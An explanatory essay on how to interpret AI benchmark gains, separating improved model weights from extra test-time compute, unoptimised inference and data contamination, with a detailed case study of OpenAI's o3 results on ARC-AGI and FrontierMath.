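# Do AI benchmark gains come from better models, more test-time compute or unoptimised inference?

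## What can raise a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. The tasks may be competition mathematics problems, bugs in real software or puzzles made of coloured grids. The score is usually the share of tasks that an AI system gets right. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a system, and investors, journalists and governments use them to measure how fast AI is advancing. A higher score often comes from a better model, but the newer system may also have used far more computation on each question than the older one. It may also have been tested in an unfinished state, when it cost more to run or worked less well than it would a few months later. The argument over how to interpret such gains became prominent in December 2024, when OpenAI reported record scores for o3, a system that was very expensive to run.

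### Training and answering

The models are neural networks, which contain a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input becomes an output. Developers train the weights in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The network processes text as tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of one. Developers then refine the resulting base model, for example with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm shifts the weights towards outputs that earn a reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct.

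A model's weights stay fixed after training. The model then answers questions by producing one token at a time, and every token takes computation. Researchers call this stage inference, and the computation it uses is inference compute or test-time compute. If a model writes 50,000 tokens of working before it answers, it uses roughly a hundred times as much test-time compute as it would writing 500. A benchmark run also needs a harness, the software that gives the model prompts and tools and collects its answers.

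A developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a training run for a leading model costs about $500 million in computation alone. If training costs T and each answer costs q, then N answers cost T + Nq in total, or T/N + q each. Spread over ten billion answers, $500 million comes to five cents an answer, and over a hundred billion it comes to half a cent, but q does not fall with use. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a commentary on essays by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, notes that better training benefits every later query, while the full cost of extra inference goes to improving a single one. However, users can adjust q by spending little on easy questions and much more on hard ones. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* lists this flexibility among the main differences between the two ways of scaling.

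### How the cost of an answer became a variable

For most of the past decade, gains in capability came largely from bigger training runs, and people comparing models could mostly ignore how much compute each answer used. They could no longer safely do so after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, or intermediate working, before answering.

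OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning in one chart and with the time the model spent thinking in the other. On the 2024 exam, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

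The rise from 74% to 93% involved no further training of o1, only more attempts and a way to pick among them. The rise from 12% to 74% is harder to explain, because o1 had different weights, wrote much more, and was run at its highest test-time setting. Voting over 64 attempts lifted GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%, according to the announcement's appendix, which is still far below o1's 74%. But OpenAI published no token counts, so nobody outside the company could say how much computation each score took.

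A day later ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of grid puzzles called ARC-AGI, published its own test of an early version of the model, o1-preview. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave o1-preview 21.2% on the public puzzles and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21%. The scores were nearly equal, but o1-preview took an average of 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude took 0.3. ARC Prize concluded that there is no objective way to report a single score for a system that can use a variable amount of test-time compute.

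Reasoning models also differ in how many tokens they use to reach similar scores. *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*, a Microsoft Research comparison of nine models by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on the 2025 AIME, although Claude used at least two and a half times as many tokens. Even when the same model was given the same question repeatedly, its output varied enough in length to change the cost by up to 40%. Reasoning models are no longer a special class of system, because developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

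### Three explanations and their predictions

A benchmark score can be written as a function, S(w, c, h), where w is the model's weights, c is the test-time compute per task and h is the harness. Headline comparisons are between the scores of a new system and an old one, and often all three inputs have changed. Explanations for the gain are claims about what the score would be if only some of the inputs had changed.

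If the model improved, the new weights should score higher than the old ones when both run in the same harness with the same compute c.

If the gain came from more test-time compute instead, the new model's lead should shrink or vanish when both models get the same amount, whether that is the new model's larger budget or the old model's smaller one.

The claim that inference was unoptimised needs a different test, one that keeps the new weights and changes how people run them. If it is right, the same weights will later reach the same score more cheaply, or reach a higher score in a better harness. This claim is an odd fit with the other two, because a wasteful way of running a model does not raise its score. It raises the bill, and a poor harness pushes the score down. So unoptimised inference cannot by itself account for a gain. What it can do is make the gain look more expensive, or smaller,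 than the weights warrant. (A harness can produce an apparent gain in one case, when the new model was tested in a good one and the old model in a bad one.)

Comparing models at matched compute is also complicated, because training can improve how well a model uses a large budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute ran successive generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models under shared conditions. They found that newer models usually pulled ahead at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A comparison at one small shared budget can therefore miss a real improvement in the model. They advise matching budgets across a wide range. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also warns against treating one long line of reasoning and many separate attempts as interchangeable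 merely because they use the same budget.

All three explanations can apply to a single result. Suppose a developer announces an increase from 30 to 60 tasks solved on a 100-task benchmark.

| Run | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, as first reported | 100,000 | $1 | 30 |
| Old model, larger budget | 1,000,000 | $10 | 45 |
| New model, at launch | 1,000,000 | $10 | 60 |
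| New model, six months later, cheaper to run | 1,000,000 | $2 | 60 |
| New model, six months later, cheaper to run and with a repaired harness | 1,000,000 | $2 | 66 |

The announced gain was 30 tasks. With the new model's budget, the old model trails by only 15, so spending accounts for a good part of the gain. The new model still leads by 15 tasks at matched compute, so the model improved too. The launch run was also unoptimised in both senses, since the same weights later did the same work for a fifth of the price and solved six more tasks once the harness was fixed.

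In this example, the new model used the same token budget at launch and six months later, but that budget cost 80% less by then. A comparison "at matched compute" can therefore come out differently depending on whether the evaluator holds tokens or dollars equal.

### Training on the test

Data contamination can also raise a score. If the benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data, the model can score well by recalling them. What it recalls is stored in the weights, so a contaminated model keeps its lead at matched compute, in any harness and at any price, and none of these comparisons can distinguish it from a better model.

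Benchmark problems commonly leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from public software projects, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to test whether three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised parts of the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI compared this to students seeing an exam beforehand, who may not have memorised the answers but will do better than students who haven't seen it. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but a later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's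 tasks were broken.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates how much leaked test questions raise scores. The study gave base models a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the answers, though none of that text was in the input. The study then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among four models to last. Two of the others lost less than two points. This adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked questions without relying on memory, but it also misses any leaks the test didn't reveal.

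The better remedy is to change the questions. When the same researchers ran two coding agents on altered versions of 89 familiar tasks, one agent's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and the other's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the altered tasks could be harder.

### What depends on the answer

These distinctions matter largely because of cost. If a gain comes from better weights, every later user can have it for roughly the old price per answer, but if it comes from spending more on inference, users must pay for it again on each question. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* draws the pessimistic conclusion from this that recent benchmark progress does not reflect progress in "answer quality per $". That follows only if the cost of a given answer does not change, so it matters whether the first runs of a system were unoptimised.

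The source of the gains also matters for whether progress can continue. ARC Prize read OpenAI's chart of thinking time as showing that accuracy rises by equal steps only when computation is multiplied. If each tenfold increase adds ten points, gaining thirty points raises the cost of a question from $1 to $1,000, and few people have many questions worth that much. Cost also limits training. Bengio and colleagues cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation of models, but a developer can spread that sum over all of a model's users. The source of the gains matters to governments too. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences for policy depend crucially on whether developers use the new inference compute mainly to serve customers or to train further models.

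An underestimate matters more in safety testing, because a low score can give false reassurance. Evaluators usually cap the tokens a model may use on each task. If its score is still rising when it hits the cap, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, as the AI Security Institute explains in *More compute, more capability*. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the institute estimated that the best models had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled human about two hours. With a cap of 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. An official who saw only the first estimate would have underestimated the models sevenfold on this measure. As token prices fall, more people can afford the larger budget.

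## What was run in the o3 tests of December 2024

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1, but did not release it until the following April. Until then, almost nobody outside the company could run the model, and people argued about it from a few published scores. The first step in checking such scores is to establish which weights and prompt the testers used, how many attempts the model made at each task, and how many tokens it used. For o3, the fullest record is ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which gives token counts next to the scores.

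### The puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, has a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. A solver has to work out the rule and apply it to the unpaired grid. According to heise online's *OpenAI o3*, this is particularly hard for language models because they must infer the rule from as few as two examples.

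People find the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private evaluation set and between them solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Large language models had made almost no progress, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

ARC Prize tested o3 on 400 public puzzles and 100 "semi-private" ones. It doesn't publish the semi-private puzzles, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test a commercial model, so OpenAI could have seen them during tests of its earlier models. A commenter in *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspected OpenAI of having trained on them but offered no evidence.

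### Six attempts and 1,024 attempts

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 at two settings, with 6 and 1,024 samples (complete attempts) per puzzle. The last column shows the published token totals divided by the number of puzzles and by the number of samples per puzzle.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 |
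| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 |
| Public (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,300 |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 |

On the semi-private set, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs. The large run scored 11.8 points higher because o3 made more attempts, not because it thought longer in each one. The large run used 170 times as many tokens but took only roughly ten times as long (13.8 minutes per puzzle against 1.3), so OpenAI must have run many of the attempts in parallel.

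ARC Prize later described the setting in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. OpenAI had told the testers to set an extra "sample" parameter, separate from the usual one for reasoning effort. ARC Prize groups this with methods that run a model repeatedly and choose an answer by vote or consensus, though OpenAI did not publish how o3 chose its answer.

Going from 6 samples per puzzle to 1,024 multiplies the computation by about 171, or 2.23 factors of ten. The score rose by 11.8 points, or 5.3 points per tenfold increase. If that rate held, o3 would score about 93% with 10,240 samples per puzzle. The rate is rough because it comes from two scores on 100 puzzles, and each score could be off by about four points through chance alone. On the public set, the score rose by 3.9 points per tenfold increase in samples.

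The two sets look more alike when compared by failure rate. With 171 times as many attempts, the rate roughly halved on both, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private puzzles and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public ones. A chart can make this improvement look more efficient than it is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* criticises the habit of putting computation on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where a 171-fold increase takes up little more than two tenfold steps.

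In the public rows, attempts in the large run averaged half the length of those in the small one. Either o3 wrote less per attempt or one of the totals is wrong, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. The claim that only the number of attempts changed is therefore reliable for the semi-private runs but not for the public ones.

### A bill that changed without a new run

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so every dollar figure for these runs is a token count multiplied by another model's price. ARC Prize has twice changed which model's price it uses.

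ARC Prize first calculated the cost of the o3 tests using o1's price of $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, which was ten times higher. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million. The first three price columns below apply each price to the published token counts, and the last gives the cost in ARC Prize's table after the second revision.

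| Run | At $60 (o1) | At $600 (o1-pro) | At $80 (o3-pro) | Listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 6 samples | $20 | $201 | $27 | $26 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples | $3,420 | $34,200 | $4,560 | $4,560 |
| Public, 6 samples | $17 | $167 | $22 | $167 |
| Public, 1,024 samples | $1,425 | $14,250 | $1,900 | $1,900 |

Three of the four costs ARC Prize lists match the new price of $80 per million tokens. The exception is the third, which lists a total of $66,772 for the 6-sample public run. That works out at about $600 per million tokens, so the row seems to use the old o1-pro price. At the new price, the run would cost $8,880. In the table, a public puzzle appears to cost six times as much as a semi-private one, although o3 used fewer tokens on it.

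The revisions caused confusion elsewhere too. In spring 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported the rise from about $3,000. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* used the new price of $200 for the small run and noted that the large run used 172 times as much computation, but it gave the old price of $3,400 for the large run, when the new one would have been about $34,000.

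In a social media thread that April, Ord (2025) recalled being told that the price would soon come down, and pointed out that it had instead gone up tenfold. He added that o3 had seemed to break away from the trend of o1's scores against cost on the original chart, but was "barely above" that trend on the revised one. ARC Prize had run no new tests, however, so the tokens and scores were the same and only the assumed price had changed. At o3-pro's price, the 6-sample run costs about $27, close to the original figure, so this part of Ord's objection largely no longer applies.

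The three prices don't measure what the computation cost OpenAI. A LessWrong commenter noted that GPT-4o sold for $10 per million output tokens, and inferred that if o1 was of similar size, its price was at least six times what it needed to be. Tokens are a better measure of the computation because ARC Prize counted them.

### How far o3 was ahead of o1

The small run is better evidence than the large run that the model had improved, though the large run attracted more attention. o1 scored 35% on the same semi-private puzzles at its highest setting, according to ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, so its 41-point lead did not depend on the large run's 1,018 additional attempts per puzzle.

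Six attempts still add up to a lot of computation. o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle and o1 used 22,000, a fifteenfold difference. Nobody published a run of o1 with the larger budget, so its score there is a guess, but ARC Prize's figures for o1's three settings allow a rough one:

| o1 setting | Tokens per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| Medium | 13,000 | 31% |
| High | 22,000 | 35% |

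Between its low and high settings, o1 gained 29 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, it would score almost 70% with 335,000 tokens, only six points below o3. But the returns were already shrinking, and between medium and high it gained 17.5 points per tenfold increase. At that lower rate, it would score 56%, twenty points below o3.

The comparison can also go the other way, by reducing o3 to a single attempt. At 5.3 points per tenfold increase, going from six attempts to one would lower o3's score by about four points, to near 72% with 56,000 tokens. The same two lines put o1 at 42% to 47% with that budget. This method needs a much shorter extrapolation for o1, but it relies on a one-attempt score for o3 that nobody reported, and the first few votes may add more to the score than later ones. o3 still leads in every version of the calculation, but the size of its lead depends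 heavily on how much more tokens would have raised o1's score.

### Training on the puzzles

o3 had one advantage that this arithmetic can't remove. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, which comes to 300 of 400 puzzles. People have described this loosely. Ord's thread refers to the "public test set", but these were puzzles that ARC Prize had published for training, separate from the 100 it used for the headline scores.

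Training o3 on the training puzzles broke no rule, but, as a LessWrong commenter argued, it makes the comparison with earlier language models less even if those models weren't trained on them. The leading entries in ARC Prize's own contest also used the training puzzles. By then, an ensemble of low-compute entries could score 81% on the private evaluation puzzles, though nobody took that to mean the ensemble was more intelligent than o1.

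It is unknown how much training on ARC puzzles helped o3. ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, and Ord noted in April that OpenAI had released no such comparison. o3 trained on only three hundred puzzles, and each puzzle has its own rule, so it could not have answered the semi-private set from memory. But it could have learned what kinds of rule to expect, and how to read grids written out as text. Some of the improvement in the weights may therefore have been specific to ARC puzzles.

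### Chollet and the sceptics

François Chollet, who created the benchmark and wrote ARC Prize's report, argued that the scores were not simply the result of "brute force compute". In his account, models such as GPT-4 store a vast number of small programs learned from human text, and respond to a prompt by retrieving a matching program and running it. This fails when a puzzle's rule is new, because the model has to combine pieces into a program it has never stored. Chollet believed o3 could build such a program, with its chain of thought serving as the program.

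Chollet's evidence was the benchmark's history. Over years, larger GPT models had raised the score from 0% to 5%, while crude programs that enumerated possible rules had reached up to 50%. Chollet wrote that running GPT-4 with more computation would not have produced o3's results. GPT-4o's small gain from voting on the AIME also suggests this.

Chollet speculates in the report that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while a second model judges which are promising, somewhat as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through moves. The published token counts can be explained without this kind of search. The large run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, which is about 1,024 attempts of 56,000 tokens each. Commenters on LessWrong also repeated a rumour that o3 simply took the most common answer. Even so, o3 could have searched within each attempt.

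One sceptic in that discussion reasoned that a system that needs thousands of dollars for one puzzle is probably generating a huge number of candidate answers, which works only for well-defined problems whose answers are easy to check. Another thought 55,000 tokens was suspiciously many for a small puzzle, and suggested that o3 was still trying hypotheses one after another. This commenter noted that Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess by checking 200 million moves a second, but that the same approach failed at Go because the possibilities multiply too fast. ARC puzzles seemed to this commenter more like chess, and science more like Go.

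According to Ord, o3 wrote about 137 pages in each attempt at a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes. The 1,024 attempts came to 43 million words, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The token counts support each side on a different run. Using 171 times as many attempts to halve the failures looks a lot like brute force. The 6-sample score does not, at least not in the sense of trying answers until one fits, because six attempts give little chance of a lucky answer. The counts don't show how o3 spent the 56,000 tokens within an attempt, which is what the claim that it enumerates hypotheses is about. Chollet also thought that o3 explored a great many paths. The disagreement is over how well it chose them, and whether it would choose as well on problems that are harder to check.

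### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3, and ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Both scores were lower than those from December.

The released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, which ARC Prize has since called o3-preview. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model could take images as input, had less test-time compute available and was tuned for chat and product use. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, although its training data probably included some from the web. It was also smaller and had a different architecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Because the weights, the compute and the ARC training all changed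 at once, the drop from 75.7% to 53% can't be attributed to any one of them.

At the high setting, the released model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to rank that result because the puzzles that came back first were the easier ones. If every missing answer had counted as wrong, the score would have been 30%. A few months later, ARC Prize listed 60.8% for the same setting, at $0.50 per puzzle. o3-pro cost eight times as much and scored slightly less, at 59.3%.

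These later figures are the best sign that o3's lead did not come entirely from higher spending. The released o3 beat o1's best score by 26 points for less than half the price per puzzle ($0.50 against $1.31), without direct training on ARC. Price is an imperfect measure of computation, since OpenAI may have charged less per token. But if o3's lead had depended on a huge budget, the released model should have lost more of it when run on a much smaller one. Using the 53% score, Ord estimated that the released o3 kept about half of o3-preview's gain over o1, and was impressed by how cheaply it did so.

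On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark from March 2025, the released o3 scored under 3% at first and later 6.5% at the high setting. The scores for o3-preview are only estimates, about 4% with the small budget and no more than 20% with the large one. Some people on LessWrong took Chollet's early forecast of a low score as a sign that o3-preview had overfitted to the first version. It may have, but ARC Prize designed the new puzzles to require more steps and more abstract rules, so a model that had learned to solve the old ones without overfitting could also fail them.

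### FrontierMath

In December OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Most rival models at the time solved around 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 itself and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

In December, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's chart had a two-tone bar without a clear label. Readers on LessWrong measured the darker part at 7% or 8% and guessed that it represented a single attempt. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that this lower figure matched Epoch AI's result. If the darker part shows o3 with an ordinary compute budget, most of the jump from 2% to 25% came from test-time compute. But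 OpenAI never published the number of samples or tokens, so the calculation that works for ARC can't be done here.

Commenters also established that OpenAI had submitted one answer per problem. That rules out scoring in which a problem counts as solved if any of several submitted answers is right. A system can still use a lot of computation under this rule by making a thousand attempts in private and submitting the most common answer.

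Epoch AI suggested further reasons for the gap between the 25% and 10% scores. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, and the problems differed, with 180 in one version of the benchmark and 290 in the other, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The model also differed, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and owned its 300 core problems. It also had the solutions, except those to a 50-problem holdout set that was still unfinished when Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described the arrangement. Nothing in that document shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders could not rule this out for the December score, whereas they could have with a properly secret test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Both of o3's scores come from uncorrected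 versions, so neither is comparable with a score on the corrected set.

### What people meant by "unoptimised"

Many people defended o3 against complaints about its cost by saying that OpenAI had not optimised it yet. This could mean several things, with different consequences.

In the *o3* discussion on LessWrong, commenter Thane Ruthenis disputed the idea that OpenAI had gone from o1 to o3 in just three months. Ruthenis argued that OpenAI had held o1 back until it had versions efficient enough to sell, but had shown o3 much earlier in its development, when the model was still "severely unoptimized" and cost thousands of dollars per task. Consistent with this, OpenAI employee Wenda Zhou later said the released o3 had been optimised to be more cost-efficient, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Zhou was comparing two different models,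 though, so the remark doesn't show how much cheaper o3-preview itself could have become.

OpenAI staff also said that they had not optimised the prompt, which told the model to work out a single rule that would turn each puzzle's first grids into their partners. Its author, Brandon McKinzie, said he chose a format that looked clean and did no further work on it. The prompt is part of the harness and is a separate issue from cost. A better one might have raised o3-preview's score above 75.7%.

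Others at OpenAI meant that they had not optimised the model for ARC. Rythm Garg said that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the team had done no further tuning for them on the final version. His statement is about training, not inference. It is also compatible with what worried the critics, since OpenAI could train on 300 ARC puzzles without setting out to build an ARC solver.

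### A forecast and a reply

The cost version of the claim came with a prediction. It began with an estimate by another commenter, LGS, who read a cost of about $3,644 per puzzle off ARC Prize's chart and applied it to FrontierMath. At that rate the FrontierMath run would have cost about $1 million, or $14,500 for each correct answer, which LGS thought was more than a specialist mathematician would charge. (OpenAI published no cost for that run, and it may have used far fewer attempts.)

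A commenter in the thread replied that it was a mistake to judge o3 by its current price. Now that a system could solve such problems at all, they argued, the cost would probably fall by orders of magnitude within months as OpenAI found shortcuts. They guessed that OpenAI had deliberately run an unoptimised model because a headline in December would attract more investment than the $900,000 it might save by waiting half a year.

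LGS objected that earlier milestones such as GPT-4 and AlphaZero had not become a thousand times cheaper within five months of release. Six years after AlphaZero's announcement, LGS knew of no version that was a thousand times faster, although many people had wanted one.

The other commenter, who held the view only weakly, answered that those were the wrong comparisons. Companies usually announce a model when it is nearly ready to sell, after making the easy savings. The commenter argued that OpenAI had announced o3 much earlier, with next to no work on efficiency, so those savings were still to come. LGS was not persuaded. As far as LGS knew, OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before releasing it, but had not started with a slower version and then sped it up. Even the most extreme public guesses about the model's size, two trillion parameters in training and 200 billion at release, would allow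 only a tenfold saving.

The precedents are evidence against a thousandfold fall in the cost of running the same network once. They are weaker evidence against a fall in the cost of a correct answer, because o3-preview's largest bill came from repeated attempts. Cutting the attempts from 1,024 to six would save more than 99% of the money but lower the score by 11.8 points, and a model that was right more often on each attempt might avoid that loss. The forecaster recognised that the prediction depended on needing fewer attempts. If a model of a given size needs a certain number of attempts to solve a hard problem, engineering cannot reduce that number, and the forecaster said they would then think much less of scaling up inference. The o3 released in April did not settle the question, because it was far cheaper than o3-preview but also scored lower.

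## How extra computation raises a score

The same trained model can score higher if it writes more before answering, makes many attempts, or tries again after feedback. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods into long chains of thought, parallel sampling, multi-turn correction and tree search, in which a program extends promising partial solutions and drops the rest. The resulting scores mean different things, and some can be achieved only with access to the answer key.

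### A longer chain of thought

A language model computes each new token from all the text so far, including what it has just written. It can therefore build on intermediate results, or detect an error and backtrack. A longer chain of thought allows more of these steps.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports in full Microsoft's comparison of five reasoning models and four conventional ones on eight kinds of task, usually with five runs per question. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-4o averaged 7% and o1 73%. On 3SAT, a set of logic problems with many constraints to satisfy at once, they averaged 13% and 89%. The gap was narrower on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, where they averaged 48% and 77%.

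Like OpenAI's launch figures for o1, those gaps mix the effect of writing more with the effect of different weights. Models write more when a question is hard, so longer answers from a single model were often a sign of difficulty. o1, for example, tended to give short answers to the questions it got right every time. Extra writing didn't always make up for the difficulty. On the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of points), token use levelled off at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels while accuracy kept falling. On a calendar-planning task, the models kept writing more as the constraints tightened, and their accuracy held up better.

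### When more thinking hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one, the model reads about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probability statements, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they asked for a particular budget, from no reasoning to thousands of tokens. In the "natural" version, they set no budget, took five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

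Claude Opus 4 got nearly every counting question right without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the distraction was snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With five distractors in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In the reasoning traces, models repeatedly returned to the irrelevant details, as if they had to use every number in the prompt.

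In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but when Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

The controlled results are better evidence that length itself makes models do worse. In the natural version, a response may be long because the model has already made a mistake. DeepSeek-R1's steep fall appeared only in the natural version, while Claude's decline on the counting questions appeared in both versions. On logic-grid puzzles, all the models got worse with length in the natural version, but the controlled results were mixed.

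Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failure, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. So a larger thinking budget will rarely explain a fall in a headline score, but an evaluator still can't assume that the largest budget is best.

### Many attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

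pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A benchmark's pass@k score is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over its tasks.

Evaluators have to estimate it because they don't know p. The usual method, which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used in *Large Language Monkeys*, is to draw N samples, count the C correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k contains at least one of them:

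1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

If two of 10 samples are correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the first formula would give 67%, and that method underestimates pass@5 on average.

Brown and colleagues' experiments, from just before the first reasoning models, made repeated sampling a standard subject of study. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt worked. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. A tiny model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics with 10,000 attempts. But more attempts can't help if each has no chance of succeeding, and on programming contest problems every model in the Pythia family still scored zero after 10,000.

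### Why the score follows the logarithm

The formula predicts much faster progress than Brown and colleagues saw. If DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, 30 attempts would have fixed over 99% of them. It fixed 56% with 250 attempts because the bugs varied widely in difficulty.

A model usually solves a task with success rate p within about 1/p attempts. (With exactly that many, the chance of success is around 63% when p is small.) So with ten times as many attempts, it can solve tasks with about a tenth of the success rate. If the benchmark has equally many tasks at each tenfold step in success rate, each tenfold increase in attempts raises the score by the same amount. For example, a benchmark of 100 tasks might have 20 at each of five success rates: 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

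| Attempts per task | Expected tasks solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | |
| 10 | 15 | 13 |
| 100 | 35 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 75 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 93 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 7 |

In the middle of the table, the score rises 20 points for each tenfold increase in computation, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. No individual task behaves this way. Extending the line in either direction gives the wrong score, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. At the bottom, even the easiest tasks are still mostly out of reach, and at the top, few tasks remain to be solved.

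The same reasoning may explain why scores rise logarithmically with the length of the chain of thought. If tasks need between a hundred and a million tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in length should let the model solve a similar number of additional tasks.

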